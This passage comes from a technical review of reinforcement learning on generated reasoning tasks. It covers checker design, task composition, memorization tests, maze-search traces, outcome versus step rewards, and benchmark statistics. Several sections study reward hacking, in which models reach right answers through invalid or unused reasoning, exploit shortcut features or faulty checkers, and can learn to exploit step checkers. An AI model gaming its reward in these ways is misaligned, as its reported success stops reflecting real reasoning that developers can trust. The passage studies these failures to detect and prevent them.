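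The same model then judged the code and a sample of the questions. An environment passed only if its checker worked without a stored answer, or if the problem was easy for a program but hard to solve by hand. The model could revise each failed environment once. Finally, it tried to solve problems at five difficulty levels, and the researchers dropped every environment where the model's success rate did not clearly fall as the level rose. They kept 418 of roughly 800 environments.

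The last filter catches some broken checkers as well as badly set levels. A checker that accepts every answer gives a 100% success rate at every level, and one that rejects every answer gives 0%. But a checker that enforces a wrong rule, like the one for `syllogism` in Reasoning Gym, could pass if harder instances caused more errors.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these environments produced the 75.2% on BBH reported above. It also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 82.3% to 91.4% and on the 2024 AIME from 9.8% to 14.0%. The BBH result should be read with some caution because the researchers drew part of their topic list from BBH. They showed the language model one problem from each task and asked it for keywords. This probably didn't leak any answers, but it did steer the training topics toward the test. On BBEH, a harder successor to BBH, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, while always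 giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%.

He and colleagues also tested how much the programs contributed. In one variant, a program computed a reference answer and the reward depended on matching it. In another, the language model worked out the reference answers itself, without running code. BBH scores were 75.2% with the checkers, 74.9% with answers computed by programs and 68.8% with the model's own answers. On BBEH, all three scored between 14.2% and 14.6%. Running code seems to have mattered more than the choice between a checker and a stored answer.

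SCALER, by Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), similarly turns programming problems into environments. Xiang and colleagues followed both methods when they used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write part of their collection. They kept an environment only if the same model could solve more than 95% of the problems sampled from it. This filter removes many faulty tasks, but it also removes any task too hard for the model that wrote it.

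Zeng and colleagues had less success. When they tried using leading language models to write environments, they got ambiguous prompts, generators that were slow or produced invalid or repetitive problems, and checkers that failed on unexpected answers. The models also had trouble inventing tasks that are much easier to check than to solve. The researchers therefore wrote their environments by hand.

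Language models have become much better programmers since those attempts, so the case for having them write the generators and checkers is probably stronger now. Human-written code has defects too, as Reasoning Gym and SynLogic show. Generators and checkers need the same tests whether a person or a model writes them.

### Building new environments out of old ones

Xiang and colleagues get more variety from a fixed collection of environments by joining them. Their method, RACES, treats each environment as a function with an input type and an output type. If one environment produces a list and another takes a list, the second can work on the output of the first. The combined environment is also a function, so it can be extended in the same way.

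Suppose a four-step chain starts from the list [3, 8, 5]. The table shows the correct outputs and the answers from two rollouts.

| Step | Task | Correct output | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double every number | [6, 16, 10] | [6, 16, 10] | [6, 16, 10] |
| 2 | Remove the largest number | [6, 10] | [6, 16] | [6, 10] |
| 3 | Add the numbers | 16 | 22 | 15 |
| 4 | Write the sum in binary | 10000 | 10110 | 10000 |

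The reward is K/t, where t is the number of steps and K is the number of correct outputs before the first mistake. Rollout A makes its first mistake at step 2 and gets 1/4, although it does steps 3 and 4 correctly on the wrong list. Rollout B gets 2/4. Its final output is right but doesn't follow from the 15 in the line above.

This partial credit helps when chains are long. Suppose a chain has six steps and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. The model completes the chain 1.6% of the time. If only complete chains earned a reward, about 12% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. With the prefix reward, the rollouts earn different rewards in more than 99% of groups.

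RACES has four ways, called operators, to turn environments into a problem:

- SEQUENTIAL gives the steps in order and asks for every intermediate output, as in the example.
- PARALLEL puts several unrelated problems into one prompt. The reward is the share that the model solves.
- SORT gives the starting value, the final output and the steps in random order. The model has to find an order that works, and the checker runs it. In the example, removing the largest number before doubling would also count as correct.
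- SELECT adds steps that don't belong, so the model has to choose the right ones as well as order them.

To find usable chains, a program tries compatible environments one after another and runs each on the current value. It discards steps that crash, take more than two seconds or return to an earlier value. It also discards outputs such as 0, 1 and integers above 500. Matching types alone would allow many impossible or trivial chains.

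The researchers compared training on composed problems with training on the same environments one at a time. Within each comparison, both versions used the same number of instances and training steps. The scores are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model and number of environments | Before training | Individual tasks | Composed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 300 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 51.3 |
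| Qwen3-14B, 300 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 50 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 300 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Composition helped in all four cases. With the 4-billion-parameter model, composing 50 environments worked slightly better than using 300 individually. The model earned higher rewards during training on the individual tasks, so reward was again a poor predictor of results elsewhere.

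However, training on equal numbers of instances gave the models unequal amounts of practice. In the runs with the two larger models, each SEQUENTIAL or PARALLEL problem contained 2 to 12 tasks, 7 on average, so the model solved many more tasks and probably wrote much longer answers than with individual tasks. A comparison at equal compute would be more informative. Also, in the first row, about 42% of the advantage over individual tasks comes from IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions. Practice at giving several outputs in a required form might raise that score without improving reasoning.

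Training on longer chains did not reliably improve results. When the researchers trained on SEQUENTIAL problems of a single length, from two to six steps, the averages all fell between 50.7 and 51.2. SELECT was too hard for the 4-billion-parameter model, which earned almost no reward on it, so they left it out of those experiments.

Composition also spreads defects. If about one task in eight were faulty, as in Reasoning Gym, more than half of chains of six randomly chosen tasks would include at least one faulty task. Developers should therefore test each environment thoroughly before joining them.

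### Which tasks help

A single environment can teach a model much that is useful elsewhere, although the multiplication runs might suggest otherwise. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* trained Qwen3-4B only on problems from the logic generator ScaleLogic and tested it on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two with questions largely about science. Its average score rose from 49.39% to 60.05% after 414 training steps in the richest logic, with proofs up to 14 steps deep. An 8-billion-parameter model improved almost as much, from 50.93% to 60.53%.

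The gain depended strongly on the logic. The table compares models trained to depth 12, except for the simplest logic, where the depth was 16 because the original model already solved most shallower problems. The number of training steps in the last row is estimated from the paper's results at depths 8 and 14.

| Logic | Gain at matched depth | Training steps at that depth | Largest gain at any depth |
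|---|---|---|---|
| "If-then" rules only | 0.49 | 12 | 2.61 |
| Adds "and" | 2.04 | 24 | 2.57 |
| Adds "not" | 2.31 | 34 | 4.53 |
| Adds "or" | 4.90 | 102 | 6.79 |
| Adds rules about everyone | 8.10 | About 280 | 10.66 |

On its own, the comparison at matched depth is weak evidence, because the larger gains could come from extra training. Each model trained until it solved 90% of its own problems, which took over 20 times as many steps in the richest logic as in the simplest.

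The paper therefore also compared models after about 100 training steps. The model trained on the simplest logic had gained 2.32 points after 80 steps, and the one trained on the richest had gained 6.33 after 98. The difference in training steps can't easily explain this 4-point gap. The simplest problems in this comparison had proofs up to 96 steps deep, while the richest had proofs of at most 8, so long chains of easy inferences transferred less than short proofs that required more kinds of reasoning.

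The richest logic has rules about everyone, includes several people in each problem and lets a proof use the same rule more than once. Any of these features might contribute to the transfer, so it is harder to say which one matters. At depth 8, increasing the number of candidate answers from two to four raised the benchmark average from 52.5% to 55.7%, but increasing it to six raised the average only to 56.3%.

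The headline gain of 10.66 points also depends on which benchmarks are included. More than half of it comes from three mathematics competitions with 100 problems in total. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was 7.3 points, which is still large for a model that was trained only on invented words such as "wumex".

To test whether the reward for correct answers was necessary, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* trained other copies of the model on the same depth-8 problems. It trained two with reinforcement learning that ignored correctness, rewarding one for putting its answer in the required format and the other at random. It trained a third to imitate correct written proofs (supervised fine-tuning).

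| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Imitating proofs, one pass through the data | 89.8% | 25.0% |
| Imitating proofs, two passes | 97.3% | 24.1% |

Neither of the two alternative rewards helped, so the gain isn't explained by seeing the problems or practicing the answer format. Imitation produced the best score on new logic problems but halved the benchmark average, so anyone choosing among these models by in-distribution accuracy alone would have picked the worst one for general use.

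The imitation result does not show that supervised training must fail. The model imitated proofs that contained only the successful derivation, without the search that led to it. In an audit of correct answers, it made about 7 statements per problem, compared with 50 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times higher. Imitating longer traces that include the search, with smaller updates, would be a better test of whether reinforcement learning itself is needed.

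The controls also don't establish what the successful model learned. During training, its responses to the logic problems grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens, while responses from the models trained with format-only and random rewards got shorter. A model that had only learned to work longer on a problem might show the same pattern of scores.

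## Testing whether a trained model learned the procedure

A model can score well on its training tasks by using the intended procedure or another method that gives the same answers. The table lists five kinds of test that help tell which it used, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good score makes unlikely | What can still earn a good score |
|---|---|---|
| New instances from the training generator | Stored answers | Any statistical feature or checker trick that the generator allows |
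| Renamed or reworded instances | Reliance on particular names or phrases | Rules about structure, such as counting roads |
| Instances from a second sampler | Features specific to the first sampler | Features that both samplers share |
| Changed rules | A fixed link from problem to answer | A procedure that works only on small problems |
| A check of each step in the trace | Right answers after faulty written steps | Valid steps that the model doesn't use to reach its answer |

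A model that has learned the procedure can still score badly. When the rules change, it may carry out the old procedure perfectly and ignore the new rule. On problems from a second sampler, it may just be unfamiliar with the layout. It helps to test the original model alongside the trained one, because training can't have caused a weakness that was already there.

### Memorization in Knights and Knaves puzzles

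In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". Ben can't be a knight, because then his statement would be false. So Ben is a knave, and since they can't both be knaves, Ann is a knight. If Ben instead says "Exactly one of us is a knight", the puzzle looks almost the same, but now Ann is the knave and Ben the knight. A model that memorized the first puzzle would probably repeat the old answer.

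Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used small changes like this to define a memorization score. It is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after the change:

score = (solved originally − solved both before and after the change) / total.

Suppose a model solves 900 of its 1,000 training puzzles and still solves 400 of those 900 after one statement in each changes. Its score is (900 − 400)/1,000 = 0.50.

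A model can solve a puzzle and fail a changed version of it without having memorized the original. If it solves any puzzle, old or new, 70% of the time, and its successes are independent, this will happen in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases. Researchers should therefore compare how often it happens on training puzzles with how often it happens on puzzles the model has never seen.

Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of people they tried. Scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and were around 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changing the logic of a statement caused more failures than renaming people or reordering their statements.

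The models also got better at new puzzles as they memorized more of the old ones. For example, suppose a model early in training solves 300 of 1,000 puzzles but can still solve only 30 of those after a change, for a score of 0.27. Later it solves all 1,000 and can still solve 500 after a change. The score has risen to 0.50, but the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change has dropped from 90% to 50%. The experiments showed both trends.

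Pure memorization can't explain the results on new puzzles. There are about 10^24 possible eight-person puzzles, and a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these puzzles, with answers but no worked steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. A model can therefore have a high memorization score and still make real progress.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less memorization than supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because the model learns only whether its own answer was right and isn't shown every answer. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. Its accuracy on eight-person puzzles rose from 1% to 67%. Test accuracy improved with little or no rise in the memorization score, unlike when they fine-tuned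 the model on sampled correct answers.

### Other samplers and changed rules

A trained model can pass every test on new instances from one sampler and still fail on instances from a second, as BERT did on logic puzzles. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper failure with mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of a search and the path it found. They generated the mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops.

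The model solved 79.9% of new mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which had generated its training mazes. It solved 83.2% and 54.0% of mazes from two other algorithms that make no loops, but none from two algorithms that make cave-like mazes with loops. Reinforcement learning on more Wilson mazes raised its success rate on new Wilson mazes to 89.6%, but it still solved none of the cave-like mazes.

The search method in the training records works on any maze, so the model's failures on mazes with loops show that it had not learned the method in general. The training mazes had no loops, which meant there was only one route between any two cells and the model never had to deal with alternatives. It also solved only 5 of 100 grids in which the start and goal lay in open space with no maze between them. Trivial but unusual instances like these are easy to add to any test set.

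In a changed-rules test, the developer keeps the generator but alters a rule in both the prompt and the checker. Chu and colleagues did this with General Points, a card game in which the model combines cards to reach a target number. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reinforcement learning steadily improved scores under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them even as it raised scores under the old rule.

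In-distribution scores could not have shown this difference. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that both methods reach high accuracy on the training questions.

The contrast may come more from the data than from the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) repeats the experiment and attributes the failure to fine-tuning on a single fixed prompt. Since the rule never changed in training, the model could ignore it. To test this, the paper shows the model a new rule but scores its answers by the old one. A high score then means the model is still applying the old rule. A generator that states the same rule in every prompt creates the same risk under reinforcement learning.

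Xie, Huang and colleagues also tested the models on puzzles with a changed rule, in which knights are the liars. The fine-tuned models solved almost none of these puzzles, which gave Llama3-8B a memorization score of about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, the score mostly measures that association rather than memorization of puzzles.

A model can also apply familiar arithmetic rules when a problem changes them. For *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 472 mathematics problems with altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 is 20. Qwen2.5-7B trained with outcome rewards scored 79.2% on the original problems and 43.6% on the altered ones. When trained with rewards for individual steps, it scored 81.1% on the originals and 73.4% on the altered ones. The comparison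 doesn't include the model's scores before this training, so it doesn't establish whether outcome rewards created the weakness or just failed to remove a habit from pretraining.

### Right answers after invalid searches

A program can check a whole trace from a generated task if the trace has a fixed format, as the maze traces of Valmeekam and colleagues do. These traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps an "open list" of cells it has reached but not yet explored. At each step, A* explores the cell on the list with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is what the distance to the goal would be without walls. It then adds that cell's free neighbors to the list.

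The trace has one line for each cell that A* adds to the open list or explores, with the cell's coordinates and its g and h values. A program replays the model's trace line by line and rejects it if, for example, the model enters a wall, explores a cell that is not on the open list, or gives a final path that differs from the one its search found.

The researchers also trained models on "swapped" data, where some or all of the mazes were paired with the record of a search through a different maze. They then applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The table shows each model's results, in percent, on new mazes of the kind it was trained on, before and after reinforcement learning.

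| Mazes and traces in the original training | Right answers | Valid traces among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Wilson, a quarter swapped | 64.7 → 82.5 | 84.9 → 91.9 |
| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 73.6 |
| Wilson, three quarters swapped | 60.0 → 91.2 | 30.3 → 13.2 |
| Wilson, all swapped | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Caves, correct traces | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |

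Accuracy rose in every row, while validity rose in two and fell in three. The last row is the most striking because that model had seen only correct traces. After reinforcement learning, the share of mazes where it gave a right answer with a valid trace fell from 46% to 39%, while the share where it gave a right answer with an invalid trace rose from 11% to 50%. All of the gain in accuracy came from answers with invalid traces. The most common error also changed, from badly formed lines to exploring cells that were not on the open list.

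The fully swapped model did much better than a model trained on Wilson mazes without traces, which solved 10.0% of new ones. Writing out a search through the wrong maze somehow helped. The researchers suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning. *Position* (2025), from the same group, argues that people should stop treating such text as a record of thinking.

These mazes support only limited generalizations. An invalid trace only means that the model didn't follow A*, and the model might have found the path by another sound method. Validity also varies between training runs. A second cave model started at 58.9%, and the reinforcement learning results come from one run per model.

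Pretrained models may also behave differently. After fine-tuning on Wilson mazes with correct traces, Qwen3-8B reached 99.3% accuracy on another type of maze without loops, compared with 76.6% after fine-tuning with swapped traces. The researchers did not follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In the audit of ScaleLogic rollouts from a pretrained model trained with outcome rewards, about 95% of the statements leading to correct answers were valid.

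Trace length is not a good substitute for checking the trace. On new Wilson mazes, the length of the Wilson model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the number of steps A* needed. On caves, the correlation was 0.02.

### Traces that the model doesn't need

A reasoning trace can be valid and still have no influence on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) measured this influence by cutting the trace off at each point and forcing the model to answer. The trace has no causal importance if the model gives its final answer with the same probability after three words as after the whole trace, and high importance if that probability jumps near the end.

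Another measure was sufficiency, meaning whether a reader can get the answer from the trace alone. GPT-4o-mini was given the trace with the answer removed, once with the original question and once without it. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts lead to the same answer. This test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, using outcome rewards. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer directly, with no trace, worked about as well.

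If the trace has low causal importance, that doesn't mean the model uses a shortcut. A small model may be able to do an easy calculation correctly in a single pass through its layers, in which case its answer doesn't depend on the trace. Checking the trace on such a task therefore gives little information about how the model got its answer.

### Whether outcome rewards favor sound reasoning

The opposite view is that rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for GRPO. Let p be the share of rollouts with a sound trace. Let α be the chance that a sound trace ends in a right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. Their main assumption is that α is greater than β. With many rollouts per question, the average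 training weights are then

sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

unsound traces: −p(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so on average training should make sound traces more common.

For example, let p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. The average reward is 0.41 and σ is about 0.49. Sound traces get an average weight of +1.00 and unsound ones −0.43. But an unsound trace that reaches the right answer gets +1.20, the same as a sound trace that does.

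The cave model met the theorem's main assumption but contradicted its prediction. Before reinforcement learning, about 97% of its valid traces led to a right answer, against about 10% of its invalid ones, averaged over the five kinds of test maze. Yet training reduced valid traces from 39.7% to 32.8% of all responses. Wen and colleagues expect β, the share of invalid traces that lead to a right answer, to fall during training, but it rose from 10% to 53%. This can happen because the theorem averages over all unsound traces, while training can favor the particular ones that lead to right answers.

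Their own experiments on competition mathematics do support them. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k on AIME problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. When only the answer had to be correct, the original model caught up as k grew. When a language model also had to judge the trace correct, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024.

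In the researchers' own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, however, many right answers to the easier training questions still had flawed reasoning. The advantage was also less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on one that included physics. The judge is a weak point because it might be biased toward the fuller explanations that trained models write, although the researchers checked some of its harder decisions by hand.

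In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a very small transformer on a graph task that it can't solve without writing intermediate steps. The transformer learns a general step-by-step method from outcome rewards if the training data contain enough simple instances, but learning becomes infeasible as those instances disappear.

These results suggest that outcome rewards favor sound reasoning when nothing else reaches the right answer and some instances are easy enough for sound reasoning to succeed early on. They don't favor it when the model can get the answer without a valid trace, as in the mazes and many of the Reasoning Gym tasks. For a new environment, the most useful number to track is probably β, the share of invalid traces that end in right answers. If β is increasing, a rising reward is no longer evidence of better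 reasoning.

### The formal argument that outcome rewards lead to shortcuts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that outcome rewards will push a model toward shortcuts under certain conditions. Their argument has four premises.

1. *Each problem contains a causal feature C and a shortcut feature S.* C is the logical structure that determines the answer. S is a pattern that goes with the answer only in the training data.
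2. *On the training data, S "screens off" C from the reward R.* Once S is known, C gives no further information about the reward. In symbols, R ⊥ C | S.
3. *S is much easier to learn than C.* Training needs far fewer examples to pick it up.
4. *Training prefers simple solutions.* Among representations that earn about the same reward, it tends toward the one that is easier to learn.

Training therefore favors a representation that contains S and nothing more about C. A second theorem shows that more data of the same kind won't help. Let η be the share of problem types for which the shortcut works, and δ the least average error on the others. The error across all types is then at least (1 − η)δ, however many examples the model has seen. For example, if η is 0.7 and δ is 0.5, the error is at least 0.15.

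The mathematics adds little to the premises. If a shortcut earns full reward and is easier to learn, and training favors what is easier to learn, then training favors the shortcut almost by definition. The second theorem likewise assumes that the model relies on S. The argument is still useful because it identifies screening as the premise that a generator's author can change.

In the earlier road-map example, screening held exactly when the generator produced only two maps, because the rule "yes if a road enters C" was always right and tracing the route could not improve accuracy. With all eight maps, counting roads was right 7/8 of the time, so tracing the route could still improve accuracy by 1/8. If yes and no maps match on every simple feature, those features predict the answer no better than a coin flip, and the second premise is false.

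Randomization can remove the central assumption only for features that the generator varies independently of the answer. It doesn't remove limits on problem size. If every training map needs at most three steps, a search that stops after three steps earns as much reward as a complete one, and adding more random maps with the same limit won't change that. Randomization also doesn't fix a faulty checker, such as a Sudoku checker that ignores the printed clues.

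Even when no shortcut exists, the argument doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the procedure. It might just fail to learn the task.

### Rewarding checked steps

Under Chen, Zhang and colleagues' third theorem, rewarding individual steps rules out a shortcut if the shortcut can't produce valid steps. Such rewards require a way to check the steps, which generated tasks can often provide. A simple example is the prefix reward in RACES, which gives credit for each correct intermediate output up to the first mistake.

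*VeriLogic*, by a different group (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to logic problems where a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes three sections, arguing in turn that the statement follows, that its negation follows and that neither does. The first two can include a proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check.

Each section earns its own reward, based on whether its verdict is right, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the verdict, proof and final answer agree. If the first section correctly says the statement is true but its proof fails, it earns credit for the verdict but none for the proof or for consistency. Training compares each section with the same section in the other rollouts and applies the resulting weight only to the words in that section. A weight for the final answer and the format applies to the whole response.

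The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of logic problems, with 1,700 problems in total. Every version received the premises in both Lean and English.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 90.00% |
| Random rewards | 91.94% |
| Rewards for the answer and format | 92.70% |
| Added rewards for each section | 93.67% |
| Section rewards, plus repair of failed proofs during the test | 96.53% |

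The section rewards added about 1 point, while repairing proofs during the test added almost 3. With 1,700 problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the benefit of the section rewards is uncertain. The random rewards did nearly as well as the answer rewards, which suggests that this model had little left to learn from the answers.

Giving the rewards to the wrong sections did much more harm. Swapping the rewards for the first two sections reduced accuracy to 72.75%. Spreading each section's reward over the whole response gave an accuracy of 90.76%, lower than that from training on answers alone.

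*VeriLogic* also doesn't check every step. Lean checks the formal proofs but not the English reasoning around them, and a proof that passes may not hold for the original problem if the premises were mistranslated. The "unknown" section has no proof, because failing to prove a statement doesn't show that it is unprovable. The comparison above measures right answers, so it doesn't show whether the section rewards made the reasoning more reliable.

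Yu and colleagues tried two simpler remedies on Reasoning Gym tasks. Fine-tuning on a small number of good traces before reinforcement learning raised both causal importance and sufficiency. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised both, kept accuracy about the same, and needed no expert traces.

A step checker should accept any legal step toward a solution. A maze checker that accepts only A* would penalize a correct breadth-first search, which explores cells in order of their distance from the start. A model can learn to exploit a step checker, as it can any other checker, so here too developers should keep a second check out of the reward.

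## Measuring what training on generated tasks does for other benchmarks

Training on generated tasks usually improves a model's scores on similar tasks, and often on mathematics too. The effect on programming is inconsistent, and some models get worse at tasks they could already do. Many of the reported changes are hard to distinguish from chance because they come from tests with a few dozen problems or from a single training run.

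### Reasoning Gym's tests within a category

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one Reasoning Gym category and tested it on another task from the same category. They ran each experiment three times with the same 50 test problems. The table gives the average scores in percent.

| Category | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 |
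| Algorithmic tasks | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 |

All five scores rose, but the test has only 50 problems. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 7 points for p = 0.5 and n = 50. The cognition gain of 2 points is one more problem solved.

Repeated runs on the same problems do not remove this error. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems a generator can produce and never solves the other half. If a set of 50 happens to contain 29 that it can solve, the model will score 58% in every run, and averaging three runs will still give 58%. Repetition reduces only the part of the error that comes from the model's own randomness. If every problem were a coin flip for the model, three runs would reduce the standard error from 7.1 to 4.1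 points. Real models fall between these two cases.

Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than comparing them on different ones, because an unusually easy or hard selection affects both models. The gain is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of problems, b is the number that change from wrong to right, and c is the number that change from right to wrong. Its standard error is roughly √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. If training fixes 8 of 50 problems and breaks 4, the gain is 8 points with a standard error of 6.8. The gain of 7.4 points on algorithmic tasks may be about this uncertain.

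Together, the five results are slightly stronger evidence than any one of them. The games score started at zero, so it could not fall. If training had no effect on the other four categories, and each score was as likely to rise as to fall, all four would still rise 1 time in 16. This is weak evidence of a real gain, and only one held-out task represents each category.

Larger tests are easy to generate, but running the model on them takes computing time. To measure a 2-point gain with a standard error of 1 point, a developer needs about 5,000 problems for each model if the models before and after training get different problems and both score near 50%. About 1,000 problems are enough if both models get the same ones and training changes the result on one problem in ten.

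Scores on individual tasks are less precise than the overall score because each is based on fewer problems. The test set of the Enigmata puzzle suite has 1,901 problems according to *SAT-RL* (2026), so the overall score has a standard error of at most 1.1 points. But no puzzle has more than 60 problems, so the standard error for a single puzzle can be 6.5 points, and it can reach 11.5 for one that has only 19.

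Enigmata also shows that a test's checkers matter as much as its size. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes repairs to two of the suite's puzzles, Light Up and natural-language navigation, whose checkers accepted only the stored solution even when others were valid. It also removes the crosswords, which a program had assembled with made-up filler letters. These three kinds of puzzle account for 120 problems in the test set. When the same faulty checker scores both training and testing, a model can gain points by learning which valid solution the generator tends to store, without solving any more puzzles.

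### Reasoning Gym's tests across categories and outside the library

Stojanovski and colleagues also trained models on one category and tested them on others. The scores below are percentages, and a dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Test category | Before | After algebra | After algorithmic tasks | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
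| Algorithmic tasks | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Thirteen of the 16 scores rose. The largest gain was 29.1 points in algebra, after training on algorithmic tasks. Both models tested on ARC, a set of grid puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples, lost about 2 points. The model trained on logic also got slightly worse at games.

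Some of the large gains probably come from learning something more general than the skill in the training tasks. The model trained on games stopped improving at games early in training, yet gained 21.8 points in algebra. The original model also scored only 0.8% in geometry, which suggests that it often failed to give its answer in the required form.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The same untrained model scored 89.7% on arithmetic in the within-category experiment and 29.6% here. A reported gain in arithmetic is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the tasks.

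For outside benchmarks, Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry, then tested them on all of GSM8K and MATH.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77.1 | 77.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
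| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 | 9.7 | 0.9 |

The last column combines the published standard errors of the two scores as if the scores were independent, which somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Even so, only the gain of 9.7 points is clearly more than noise. The other three results are compatible with no transfer, even though the training tasks were themselves mathematical.

Differences in the prompts may explain part of the contrast for Qwen. The GSM8K prompts gave eight worked examples before each question, while the MATH prompts gave none. Worked examples show a model how to lay out its answer, so training that taught the same thing would help more on MATH.

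### Logic puzzles and competition mathematics

Xie and colleagues also tested their Logic-RL model, trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles, on problems from AIME (2021 to 2024) and from the AMC, an easier American competition (2022 and 2023). Its scores rose by 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC. These are relative gains, which can look large when the starting score is low. Four years of AIME contain 120 problems, and a rise from 4 correct answers to 9 or from 40 to 90 would be a gain of 125%. The experiment also didn't include a comparison model trained for as long on mathematics problems.

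*LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained models on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Knights and Knaves, and nonograms (pictures reconstructed from number clues). Training on all seven raised the model's average across seven mathematics benchmarks from 44.5% to 48.2%, but the individual results are less encouraging.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.3 | 91.6 |
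| MATH | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.6 | 31.9 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.5 | 24.3 |
| Gaokao 2024 | 33.0 | 47.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 55.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

The whole gain in the average comes from the last three benchmarks, which are the smallest. Their scores correspond to 13 more correct answers out of 91 on Gaokao, 3 more out of 40 on AMC and 2 more out of 30 on AIME. On the other four, which have between 272 and 5,000 problems, scores fell by 0.7 points on average. The average weights each benchmark equally, so the 30 AIME problems count as much as the 5,000 in MATH.

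Wong and colleagues also trained a separate model on each puzzle. All eight trained models, including the one trained on all the puzzles, scored lower on Minerva-MATH than the original model. These results are weaker evidence of a loss than eight independent results would be, because every comparison uses the same score for the original model. If that score was high by chance, every trained model would look worse.

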